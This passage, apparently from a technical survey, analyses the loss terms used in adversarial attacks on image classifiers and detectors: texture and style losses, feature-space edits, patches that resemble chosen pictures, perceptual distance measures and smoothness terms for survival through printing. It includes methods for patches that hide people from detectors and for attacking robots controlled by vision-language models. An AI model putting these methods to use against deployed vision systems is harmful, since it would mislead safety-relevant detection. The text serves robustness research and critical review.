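In the attacks described so far, the style term disguises the changes to the image and the classifier term causes the misclassification. If the reference picture belongs to the target class, the style term can also help cause the misclassification. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Their objective is α times a texture loss plus β times the cross-entropy towards the target label, with no content term. The Gram matrices in the texture loss pair each channel with the channels of a neighbouring layer rather than those of the same layer, which they found gave more natural images.

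Without a content term, Bhattad and colleagues keep the object recognisable by starting from the original picture and stopping early, after one round of 14 small steps or at most three such rounds. They warn that a poorly controlled run turns the photograph into a painting. The choice of reference also matters. Texture from a random photograph produced clearly visible changes. The best results came from the photograph in the target class whose features were closest to the original's, since its Gram matrices were already similar and the picture needed less change to match them. Using the nearest photograph instead of a random one lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50, a standard classifier, only slightly, from 99.67% to 97.99%.

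They then varied both weights on ResNet-50, using the nearest photograph from the target class each time. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

| Weight on cross-entropy (β) | α = 250 | α = 500 | α = 750 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 0.0001 | 99.88% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 0.001 | 97.99% | 99.27% | 99.66% | 99.50% |
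| 0.01 | 96.26% | 95.42% | 96.32% | 96.59% |

Without a classifier term (top row), the texture loss produced the target label almost every time when α was 500 or more. Adding a tiny classifier term made a large difference only at α = 250. This fits the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on local texture than on overall shape. People can still recognise the object by its shape, which has hardly changed.

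The result doesn't carry over to AdvCam, whose style references generally have no connection with the target label, as when a rust texture is used with the target "barbershop". For the images in their viewer survey, Duan and colleagues even took the style from a second photograph of the same category as the original. That texture, if anything, supports the correct label, so the classifier term has to cause nearly all of the misclassification in those images.

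*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) describes an attack that deliberately leaves out the classifier term and uses only a style loss and a content loss. The run stops when the content loss leaves a set range or the style loss stops falling. Such an attack needs no gradients from the target model, so it suits a black-box setting, but its success depends on finding a suitable style image.

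Loss terms with the same name can do different things. The objective in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), like AdvCam's, consists of a style loss, a content loss and cross-entropy. AdvCam's content loss keeps the image close to the original, but the one in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* moves it away by mixing in content from a picture of the target class.

Bhattad and colleagues also tested whether people tolerate large changes of texture. Viewers saw an original and an altered picture together for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one, so a score of 0.5 means they couldn't tell. The texture attack at α = 250 scored 0.433, although its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.198 on a scale of 0 to 1. A standard pixel attack scored 0.497 with changes limited to 0.051, but only 0.355 with a limit of 0.21. However, at that higher limit the pixel attack's overall distortion was 0.118,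 nearly three times the texture attack's 0.041, because it changed far more of the picture by a large amount. Part of the texture attack's advantage may therefore come from altering the picture less.

### Editing the features directly

Another family of attacks changes the style statistics and then turns the result back into an image. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, run the original through the early layers of VGG-19 and use an optimiser to rescale the mean and standard deviation of each channel. In untargeted attacks, each may grow or shrink by a factor of at most 1.5. Raising only the mean by that factor turns a channel of [1, 0, 1, 0] into [1.25, 0.25, 1.25, 0.25], so the high and low points stay where they were. A Gram loss does the opposite, fixing the statistics while allowing the layout to change.

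A second network, the decoder, converts the edited activations into pixels. Xu and colleagues trained it beforehand on pairs of pictures from the same class, assuming that such pictures differ mainly in style. The decoder can't reproduce every edit faithfully, so the objective includes a content loss as well as a classifier term. The content loss compares the edited activations with those the feature extractor produces from the finished picture. The original picture affects this comparison only indirectly, through the limit on the edits.

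Viewers picked the altered picture over the original 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell them apart. 67% preferred the feature-space attack's pictures to those from Bhattad and colleagues' attack, and both attacks fooled ResNet-50 every time. When the target was a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes, 60% preferred the standard pixel attack's pictures, but that attack succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the feature-space attack.

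Such training generally gave little protection. One defended CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84.97% of unaltered pictures correctly, 54.02% under the pixel attack and 8.64% under the feature-space attack. As a control, Xu and colleagues passed pictures through the decoder without editing their style. Accuracy was still 84.01%, so the drop under the feature-space attack came from the edited statistics and not from the conversion back to pixels.

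*D-square-B* (2020) reports that capping the change in each internal activation, as one would cap the change in each pixel, does not work well. It instead adds a barrier loss that keeps the activations at a chosen layer within bounds taken from their distribution. Under the same bound, the result still looked different depending on which layer the attacker chose.

### Patches that resemble a chosen picture

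A printed patch covers whatever was underneath, so a content term has no original to preserve, and the attacker can choose any picture as the reference. In *TRAP*, which tested robots controlled by vision-language models, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used no style term but penalised the difference in deep features between their patch and a reference such as a photograph of a sports car. They note that without a constraint like this content term, the optimiser tends to produce meaningless patterns that people notice at once.

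A simpler option compares the pixels. The patch generator in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) combines the squared pixel difference from a starting patch with a perceptual loss. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, used cosine similarity for patches that hide people from a detector. With P for the patch and N for the reference picture, both treated as long lists of pixel values, their loss is

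L_sim = −( Σ P·N / (‖P‖ ‖N‖) )²

This loss reaches its lowest value, −1, when the patch exactly copies the reference. A copy at half the brightness also scores −1 because the formula divides out the overall scale. Unlike a Gram loss, it depends on layout, so a dog moved to the other side of the patch no longer matches the reference.

Guesmi and colleagues squared the similarity to slow down that term, which was improving much faster than the detection term. But squaring weakens the term's gradient only when the similarity s is below 0.5. The slope of −s² is 2s in size, compared with 1 for −s, so higher similarities give a stronger gradient than before. With pixel values between 0 and 1, even two unrelated patches of uniform noise have a similarity of about 0.75, so squaring would have made the gradient about 1.5 times as large from the start.

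They also removed the terms one at a time and measured the strength of each patch by mean average precision, which falls as the detector misses more people. Without the similarity loss, the patch turned into conspicuous noise and precision on a detector called YOLOv3-tiny fell from 6.54% to 2.54%. Without the detection loss, the patch closely resembled the reference picture and had no noticeable effect. Making the patch look like a dog therefore raised precision by only four percentage points. Other reference pictures raised it much more, to 18.43% for a bicycle and 42.67% for a cat.

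Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, kept the similarity loss and its weight of 4 when they applied the method to four vision transformers that classify whether a picture shows a person. The patches succeeded on 40.04% to 99.97% of the pictures with people, depending on the model. The patches measured 30% to 60% of the image size and were placed at random, so the models may have missed some people because a patch covered them.

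The choice of style picture also affects the strength of a patch. In *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, Wei, Yu and colleagues take the content from a cartoon and the style from an artwork, using Gram matrices for the style. They combined six styles with five cartoons and tested the patches on YOLOv2, an object detector. Averaged over the cartoons, the detector's average precision ranged from 45.94% for the most effective style to 77.84% for the least effective. With an unaltered cartoon, it was 89.91%.

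Wei and colleagues conclude that saturated and richly coloured styles produce the strongest attacks, but their figures support only the part about rich colour. The most saturated of the five styles they discuss in detail came third, with a precision of 60.27%, while ranking the five by colourfulness gives exactly the order of their attack strength. Five pictures and one detector are limited evidence, and the comparison used the same weights for every style. Feathers, one of the weakest styles, needed a larger weight on the attack term to work well, so some of the gap between styles may come from the balance between the terms.

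## Distance terms: pixel norms, colour difference, learned perceptual measures and image generators

A distance term is only as good as its agreement with what people see, and two harmless edits to a picture are a hard test of that agreement. The picture is 299 by 299 pixels and shows a bright square sign, 100 pixels high, on a plain dark background. The first edit shifts the whole picture one pixel to the right. The second adds a faint blue tint by raising every blue value by 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. Hardly anyone would notice either edit, so a good distance should be small for both.

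### Pixel norms

Write δ for the altered image minus the original, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The two most common distances are

L2 = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)  and  L∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

Suppose the background has a value of 0.1 and the sign 0.9. The shift changes one column of 100 pixels at each side of the sign, in all three colour channels, so 600 values change by 0.8. This gives an L∞ of 0.8 and an L2 of about 19.6. The tint has an L∞ of only 0.012 but an L2 of about 3.5. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) reports an average L2 of 0.92 for targeted images made by running Carlini and Wagner's attack on photographs of this size. Both harmless edits therefore have an L2 several times that of a successful attack.

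L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, so a tight L∞ limit allows the tint but rules out the shift. L2 can stay small when a few pixels change a lot, but small changes across the whole picture add up. Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged. If the tint had a random sign at each pixel, it would turn into blue grain, and both norms would stay the same.

The squared L2 norm is easy to optimise because its gradient, 2δ, pulls each pixel back in proportion to how much it has changed. L∞ is harder to optimise because only the pixel with the largest change has a nonzero gradient, and the others can grow while the optimiser corrects that one. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ whenever all the changes had dropped below it. Many other attacks leave L∞ out of the objective and clip each pixel to the allowed range after every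 step.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness, contrast and pattern. With μ for the mean of a window, σ² for its variance and σₓₓ′ for the covariance of the two windows,

SSIM = [(2μₓμₓ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μₓ′² + c₁)(σₓ² + σₓ′² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat windows. Identical windows score 1, and a picture's score is normally the average over its windows. An attack minimises 1 − SSIM. The formula uses only sums, products and one division, so software can differentiate it directly.

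Adding a constant to every pixel of a window changes its mean but not its variance or its covariance with the original, so SSIM penalises even brightening or tinting fairly lightly. It penalises changes in pattern much more. If a window eight pixels wide has the sign's edge in the middle, moving the edge by one pixel lowers the window's score to about 0.76. Few windows contain an edge, so the picture's average stays close to 1. In a picture of one-pixel-wide stripes, the same shift would swap light and dark everywhere and lower the average almost to −1, the lowest possible value.

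### Perceptual colour difference

The same change in pixel values can be obvious in one colour channel and invisible in another. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of a bright green patch. They added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of one copy and the same noise to the blue channel of the other. Both copies had the same L2 and L∞ distances from the original, but only the noise in the green channel was visible.

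CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for how different two colours look. It describes each colour by lightness L, chroma C (roughly, how vivid it is) and hue H, and combines the differences:

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ]

The scaling factors S and R_T vary with the colours and come from large studies of human colour judgements. (The full formula has three more constants, which are usually 1.) Rony and colleagues give rough thresholds for reading the result:

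| ΔE between two colours | What a viewer notices |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No difference |
| 1 to 2 | A difference on close examination |
| 2 to 10 | A difference at a glance |
| Above 10 | Different colours |

The blue tint gives a ΔE of about 1.8 on a mid-grey picture but less than 0.1 on the bright green of Zhao and colleagues' patch. SSIM computed separately for each channel ranks the two cases in the opposite order. The green patch's blue channel is nearly black, so the tint's 3 levels are a large fraction of its mean, and 1 − SSIM in that channel is about 60 times as large as on grey.

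CIEDE2000 thus penalises changes in blue only lightly in vivid greens, but it penalises even faint colour casts on grey. It also penalises movement, because it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. Where the shift turns a dark pixel at the sign's edge bright, ΔE is about 82.

Zhao and colleagues wrote a version of the formula that is differentiable from pixel values to ΔE, so that it could be used in a loss. They then replaced the pixel norm in Carlini and Wagner's objective with the L2 norm of ΔE over all pixels. They also designed a faster attack, PerC-AL, which alternates between the classifier term and the colour term instead of adding them. The table compares these two attacks at their largest budgets with Carlini and Wagner's and with DDN, an efficient L2 attack. All four made the classifier assign a chosen target label to every one of 1,000 photographs.

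| Attack | Minimises | L2 | L∞ (levels out of 255) | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| Same, with colour term | Colour difference | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| DDN | L2 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-AL | Colour difference | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

Switching to the colour term nearly doubled the largest pixel change in Carlini and Wagner's attack and cut the total colour difference by about 40%. But each attack does best on the measure it minimises, so the table doesn't show that the changes are less visible to people. The visibility thresholds apply to single pixels, not to these totals. Dividing a total by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical ΔE of 0.38 for Carlini and Wagner's images and 0.19 for PerC-AL's. Both are well under 1, so neither change should be visible in most places.

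The colour term matters more when the attacker wants extra confidence. In untargeted attacks with a required margin of κ = 40, the typical ΔE was 0.81 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.39 for PerC-AL. Changes usually cluster in parts of a picture, so an average of 0.81 can include patches that are easy to see. Zhao and colleagues' example images look cleaner with the colour term, but they acknowledge that smooth areas with little colour, such as an overcast sky, remain a problem for both kinds of attack. In one variant, they multiplied ΔE by 1 − σ, where σ measures the local variation in each 3 by 3 square. This moved the changes from smooth areas to busy ones, where people are less likely to notice them.

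### Learned perceptual distance

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that two pictures produce inside a trained network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network and keep the activations of every layer used.
2. At each position in a layer, divide the activations by their combined length across all channels, so that the result has length 1.
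3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ(x) for each picture and take the L2 distance between the lists, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The original version also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights because the measure works well without them.

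The second item on the list is the main difference from AdvCam's content term. Suppose two channels have activations of [3, 4] at some position in the original image. If the adversarial image changes them to [6, 8], the squared content difference is 25, but the LPIPS distance at that position is zero because both pairs become [0.6, 0.8] after the division. A change to [4, 3] gives a squared content difference of only 2 but an LPIPS distance of about 0.28. LPIPS therefore penalises changes in the relative strengths of the features, but not in their overall strength.

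Unlike a Gram matrix, LPIPS keeps information about position, but the deeper layers have coarse grids. In the last group of convolutional layers in VGG-19, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so a shift of one pixel has little effect there. Laidlaw and colleagues compared attacks that recolour a picture or bend it slightly with attacks that add noise. Even when people found the two kinds about equally visible, their L2 and L∞ distances were very different, while their LPIPS distances were similar.

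Across seven attacks at three strengths each, average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers said two images differed. This correlation uses averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any single image. It also depends on the feature extractor. AlexNet matched viewers' judgements best, slightly ahead of the newer ResNet-50, and even a network with random parameters matched them better than L2 did.

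Every step of LPIPS is differentiable, but the set of pictures within a given distance has a complicated shape, so an attack can't simply clip the pixels to stay inside it. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks approximates the network by a linear function at each step and then moves the picture back towards the allowed set. Their stronger attack uses a penalty and maximises

maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ − ε)

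The penalty is zero as long as the picture stays within the allowance ε, so the attack can use the whole allowance. In Carlini and Wagner's objective, the distance term always pulls the picture back towards the original. The weight λ is on the distance term here, so a larger value gives more priority to preserving the picture's appearance.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier trained on L2 attacks labelled 41.0% of pictures correctly under L2 attacks, but only 0.5% under the penalty attack. Most pictures vulnerable to an L2 attack or a bending attack were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, while the sets of pictures vulnerable to L2 and bending attacks overlapped only partly.

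Training experiments gave further evidence that LPIPS covers many kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on LPIPS attacks and tested it on five other types, including recolouring and bending. It labelled 32.5% of pictures correctly under every one of the five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the classifier trained on L2 attacks. The LPIPS attack itself still reduced the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

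### DASH: similarity as a guide for mixing attacks

A distance term doesn't have to act on pixels directly. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use SSIM to decide how to combine existing attacks, most of which know nothing about perception. Their method runs ten standard attacks on a picture, averages the results with learned mixing weights, and passes the average to another round that does the same. An eleventh option leaves the picture alone. With three rounds, the optimiser has just 33 numbers to adjust, which it learns from a set of pictures and then applies to new ones. It minimises

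1.3 · p_y + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

where p_y is the target model's probability for the correct class.

The classifier term keeps rewarding a lower p_y after the label flips. Reducing p_y from 0.4 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.51, even if the label was already wrong at 0.4. The finished images had an SSIM of about 0.94 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so their total penalty for lost similarity was about 0.06. The loss therefore strongly favours extra confidence over a slightly cleaner picture. Nafi and colleagues found that their optimiser gradually reduced the share of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the mix because that attack stops increasing confidence once the label is wrong.

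The extra confidence helped when a defender cleaned the images before classifying them, for example by JPEG compression. On one robust CIFAR-100 classifier, both DASH and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time without cleaning. Averaged over that test and four kinds of cleaning, DASH succeeded 99.77% of the time and Carlini and Wagner's attack 84.14%.

The benefit to appearance is less clear. DASH had much better SSIM scores than several recent attacks designed to produce natural-looking images. But a carefully tuned version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises plain L2, scored higher than DASH on four of the seven classifiers. On ImageNet, it reached 0.978, against 0.965 for DASH. So an attack that uses a crude distance can leave the image closer to the original, even by a perceptual measure, if it stops as soon as it succeeds.

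Nafi and colleagues also tried LPIPS in place of SSIM:

| Measure in the loss | Average success | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 99.77% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| LPIPS | 99.84% | 0.923 | 0.0155 |

Minimising LPIPS gave a worse LPIPS score than minimising 1 − SSIM did. This may reflect the scales of the two measures rather than a weakness of LPIPS as a loss. At these values 1 − SSIM is about four times as large as LPIPS, so with similar weights the LPIPS version puts less emphasis on appearance. Its slightly higher success rate fits this explanation.

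### Measures that rate images well may optimise them badly

Researchers usually choose a perceptual measure because it agrees with human ratings. A measure only has to put existing pictures in the right order to rate them, but an optimiser follows the measure's gradient to pictures that nobody has rated, where a low distance may not mean good quality.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, tested whether perceptual measures that agree better with human ratings also work better as losses. They built six measures by applying ratios like those in SSIM to the channels of a network. Five used different trained networks, and the sixth used VGG-16 with random parameters. They checked how well each measure agreed with human ratings on four collections of images. Then they used each one as the loss for training a network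 to enlarge small photographs, and scored the results with four automatic quality models.

The random network came last on all four rating tests. As a loss it came second:

| Network behind the measure | Quality with this loss alone | Quality with a discriminator added |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| VGG-16, random parameters | 57.99 | 55.71 |
| Swin Transformer | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| ConvNeXt | 56.53 | 61.64 |
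| ResNet-50 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| CLIP-ViT | 42.04 | 61.99 |

For comparison, a plain pixel loss scored 51.98 and the real photographs scored 64.36. CLIP-ViT did worse than the pixel loss, although it rated images much better than the random network did.

The discriminator in the last column is a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the image network is trained to fool it. The paper calls this an "adversarial loss", but it is unrelated to fooling a classifier. With the discriminator, the five trained networks scored almost the same and the random one fell to last place. The ability to rate images therefore mattered up to a point, beyond which rating them better brought no improvement.

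One likely cause is that a network can map many different pictures to nearly the same features. Zhang and colleagues link this to the checkerboard patterns that perceptual losses often produce. The risk should be greater in an attack, because the classifier term rewards some of the changes that the measure does not detect, but this is an inference. The study covered only one enlargement network, fixed weights and no attacks, and it used automatic models to judge quality. Its results are a good reason to test a measure inside the intended objective before relying on it, but they do not show which measures work best for attacks.

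### A generator in place of a formula

All the measures so far need someone to decide in advance which differences count. An image generator can learn this from examples. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, derive such an attack from the usual weighted sum by treating it as a probability density:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

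The victim density p_vic is proportional to exp(−c · f(x′)), so it is high where the classifier term f is low. The distance density p_dis is proportional to exp(−D(x, x′)), so it is high near the original. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p_adv(x′) = c · f(x′) + D(x, x′) + constant

This is the penalised objective again. The attack samples from the density using Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

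If D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original. An attacker who uses L2 therefore assumes that acceptable pictures look like the original plus independent noise on every pixel. Under this assumption, a picture shifted by one pixel is extremely improbable. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model trained on pictures that should count as equivalent.

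For handwritten digits, they trained the model on shifted, rotated and slightly warped copies of one original, so that small shifts would be probable under the model. They compared this attack with a version that kept the Gaussian, using settings at which people still recognised about 90% of the digits. Against an ordinary classifier not used to make the images, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time with the learned distance and 17.4% with the Gaussian. Against the classifier they did use to make the images, which was trained to resist attacks, the rates were 100% and 30.2%. The first rate reached 100% partly because they discarded failed samples.

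Even with a learned distance, the classifier term f can still leave traces of the target class in the image. A digit classifier trained to resist attacks has learned the shapes of the digits well, so lowering f tends to draw the target digit into the image. For digits, Zhang and colleagues chose Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with its cut-off to keep these traces faint.

For photographs, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on the single original. In each of its T denoising steps, the model predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner picture. The attack moves the mean to

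μ + (c/T) · Σ · g

where g is the direction that most quickly lowers the classifier term on the model's current guess of the finished picture. The weight c still controls the balance. Raising it from 5 to 20 increased the success rate on ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 91.3%, and also made the altered pictures easier for people to pick out. Fine-tuning a separate model for every photograph takes a lot of time.

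### DiffAttack and its three weights

DiffAttack avoids the fine-tuning by using Stable Diffusion, a ready-made diffusion model, as it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, first run the denoising process backwards for a few steps, which gives a noisy internal version of the photograph called a latent. An optimiser then alters the latent 30 times, and the model denoises the result into a finished picture. The objective is

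L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the untargeted loss log p_y, as in AdvCam. The other two terms use the diffusion model's attention maps, which are tables of how strongly the model's parts influence each other.

L_transfer is the variance of the diffusion model's cross-attention map for the correct label. Cross-attention maps link each area of the picture to the words of a caption such as "street sign". Minimising the variance spreads the attention evenly, so the model no longer associates the label with the object. Although L_transfer is grouped with the generator's terms, it works more like a second classifier term than a distance.

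L_structure is the squared difference between the self-attention maps for the altered latent and those for an unaltered copy. These maps link areas of the picture to each other, so they reflect its layout more than its colours.

The published weights don't measure how much each term matters, because the terms have different units. The variance of an attention map is typically tiny, so a weight of 10,000 may only bring it up to the size of the other terms. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding L_transfer, the term with the largest weight, lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

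The number of backward steps affected appearance much more than L_structure did. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better, and the unaltered photographs scored 57.8. Ten backward steps with no other controls gave 97.9, and five steps gave 66.7. Adding L_structure and a more accurate reconstruction of the original lowered the score further, but only to 62.3. With fewer steps, less of the original is lost, so there is less for a loss term to preserve.

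The generator also can't produce some images that would fool the classifier. When the attack used ResNet-50's own gradients, that network still labelled 3.7% of DiffAttack's images correctly, and Inception-v3 labelled 13.9% correctly in the same test. Most pixel attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. DiffAttack did better against classifiers that the attacker didn't use. With ResNet-50 as the source, Chen and colleagues measured an average accuracy on ten other networks of 39.2% for DiffAttack and 86.8% for PerC-AL, whose small colour changes rarely fooled them.

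### Plausible texture, but perhaps another picture

DiffAttack generates every image by denoising, which removes most pixel-level noise and fills in texture like that of the model's training photographs. The altered texture therefore usually looks plausible, but denoising doesn't require the content to stay the same. A sign with different lettering or a dog with different markings can look just as natural as the original. FID can't detect such changes because it never compares an altered image with its own original. Preserving the content depends on additional constraints, such as fine-tuning on the original, using few backward steps or adding a structure term.

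Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, deliberately drop that requirement. They fit the distance density to many pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi. They start with a handful of photographs and use an image generator to add new poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. The attack then produces a new picture of the same dog that the classifier gets wrong.

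This makes the attack easier, and a theorem in the paper explains why. If the distance density is proportional to exp(−β · D), lowering β spreads it out. This brings it closer to the victim density, as long as typical victim samples lie further from the centre than typical samples from the distance density. β is the weight on the distance in the weighted sum, so allowing more poses has much the same effect as lowering that weight.

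The attack's images can still drift away from the subject. When the classifier ranks the target label equally high for several samples, *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* offers a conservative rule of keeping the one with the lowest target probability, because those with higher probabilities are less likely to look like the same dog. The images can test whether a classifier recognises the dog in unfamiliar scenes, but even a perfect likeness can't protect a photograph that someone wants to post, because the attack produces a different photograph.

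## The smoothness term: total variation and survival through printing and cameras

Generators such as DiffAttack remove most speckle as a by-product of denoising. An optimiser that adjusts pixels directly has no such filter, and because each pixel follows its own gradient, the picture easily fills with specks. The smoothness term counteracts this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, so it needs no reference picture or feature extractor.

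Attackers use smoothness terms both to improve an image's appearance and to help it survive printing and cameras. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes one smoothness loss to make a patch less noticeable and a separate total variation loss to help it work in front of a camera.

### Total variation and its gradient

The usual smoothness term is total variation:

L_smooth = Σᵢ,ⱼ √[ (x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

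Each pixel contributes the combined size of its differences from the next pixel along each axis.

In Duan and colleagues' equation for AdvCam, the neighbouring pixels have no prime, which would make them pixels of the original image. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes variation between adjacent pixels of the altered image. As printed, the equation would define a distance term that is smallest when each altered pixel equals the average of two neighbouring pixels in the original. Minimising it would pull the picture towards a slightly blurred and shifted copy of the original, and so resist the large changes that AdvCam is supposed to allow.

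To write the gradient, let dᵢ,ⱼ be the square root belonging to pixel (i, j). A pixel appears in its own square root and in those of the two pixels before it, so

∂L/∂x′ᵢ,ⱼ = (2x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)/dᵢ,ⱼ + (x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ₋₁,ⱼ)/dᵢ₋₁,ⱼ + (x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)/dᵢ,ⱼ₋₁

For a single pixel of value 1 on a black background, this comes to √2 + 1 + 1, or about 3.41. A faint speck of value 0.1 has the same gradient, because its value cancels in every fraction. Total variation therefore pushes faint specks toward the background as strongly as bright ones. In a perfectly flat area the fractions become 0/0, so software usually adds a tiny constant under the square root.

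The term also favours large shapes over small ones. A 10-by-10-pixel white square on black has a total variation of about 39, while 100 separate white pixels, which cover the same area, have about 341.

### Absolute and squared differences

In a single row of pixels, total variation is just the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Some attacks leave out the square root and add up squared differences instead. Three rows of six pixels show what this changes:

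| Row | Pixel values | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Single edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even ramp | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both versions penalise the alternating row heavily, but they treat the edge differently. The absolute differences add up to 1 for any row that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, whether it rises in one jump or in many small steps. With squared differences, the penalty for the jump is five times the penalty for the ramp.

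Penalising squared differences between neighbouring pixels makes the optimiser blur edges. At an edge where pixel values jump from 0 to 1, raising the last dark pixel to 0.1 lowers the sum of squared differences from 1 to 0.82 but leaves the sum of absolute differences at 1. Absolute differences are therefore safer for a road sign, where people read the lettering by its edges.

### Smoothing the picture or only the change

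Total variation of the finished picture also penalises texture that was in the original. Suppose the alternating row comes from a finely striped surface. Its penalty starts at 5, and the optimiser can reduce this to 0 by turning the stripes into flat grey. The optimiser would do so even with λ at 0.

The alternative is to smooth only the change, δ = x′ − x. The total variation of δ is 0 for the untouched stripes and 5 for the flattened stripes, where δ alternates between +0.5 and −0.5. This version of the term therefore protects the original's texture, which smoothing the whole image x′ would erode.

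Smoothing δ suits attacks that add a faint pattern to a photograph. It makes little sense for a printed patch, or for rust that covers a striped surface, because the camera records only the finished surface. If that surface is smooth, δ must contain the stripes in reverse to cancel them. When the attack uses a mask, penalising the total variation of the finished picture also softens the seam, because the sum includes differences between pixels just inside the mask and their fixed neighbours outside it.

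Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, smooth only the change. They craft altered satellite pictures of ships and aircraft on one classifier and test them on others. Their optimiser maximises

−z_y + λ · Σ |A(δ)|

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and A replaces each value of δ with the average of the small square around it. They call the second part a smoothing loss that penalises fine detail, but because the optimiser maximises it, it is really a reward for whatever survives the averaging. Take a row and average over three pixels at a time. A change that alternates between +16 and −16 brightness levels leaves averages of only about 5 in size, while an even change of +16 leaves 16. In an objective that the attacker minimises, this part would need a minus sign. Without one, it would reward the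 speckle.

The reward also grows with the size of the change. An even change of 16 levels gets twice the reward of an even change of 8, whereas total variation is 0 for both. This isn't a problem in the satellite attack, which clips every change at 16 levels. In an objective like AdvCam's, which has no such limit, the reward would encourage ever larger changes.

Liu and colleagues use smoothing to help the altered pictures fool networks other than the attacker's, rather than to help them survive cameras. Networks differ in how strongly they respond to fine detail, so a speckled change tends to exploit features specific to the network the attacker used. Their results fit this explanation. For ship pictures crafted on the network Inception-ResNet-v2, the smoothing loss raised the average success rate on five other classifiers from 44.2% to 51.5%. For pictures crafted on DenseNet-121, it raised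 success on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 60.5% to 69.9%. It changed the results on the other four classifiers by less than one percentage point, but their success rates were already above 96%.

On aircraft pictures crafted on ResNet-34, raising the smoothing parameter λ from 0 to 400 increased success on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 47% to 75%, but success on the other classifiers began to fall once λ passed 200.

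### What printing and photographing remove

When a camera moves away from an object, each of its pixels collects light from a larger area. Averaging pairs of pixels imitates this. The alternating row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, the edge becomes 0, 0.5, 1, and the ramp becomes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9. The row with the highest total variation has lost all its contrast, while the other two have kept most of theirs.

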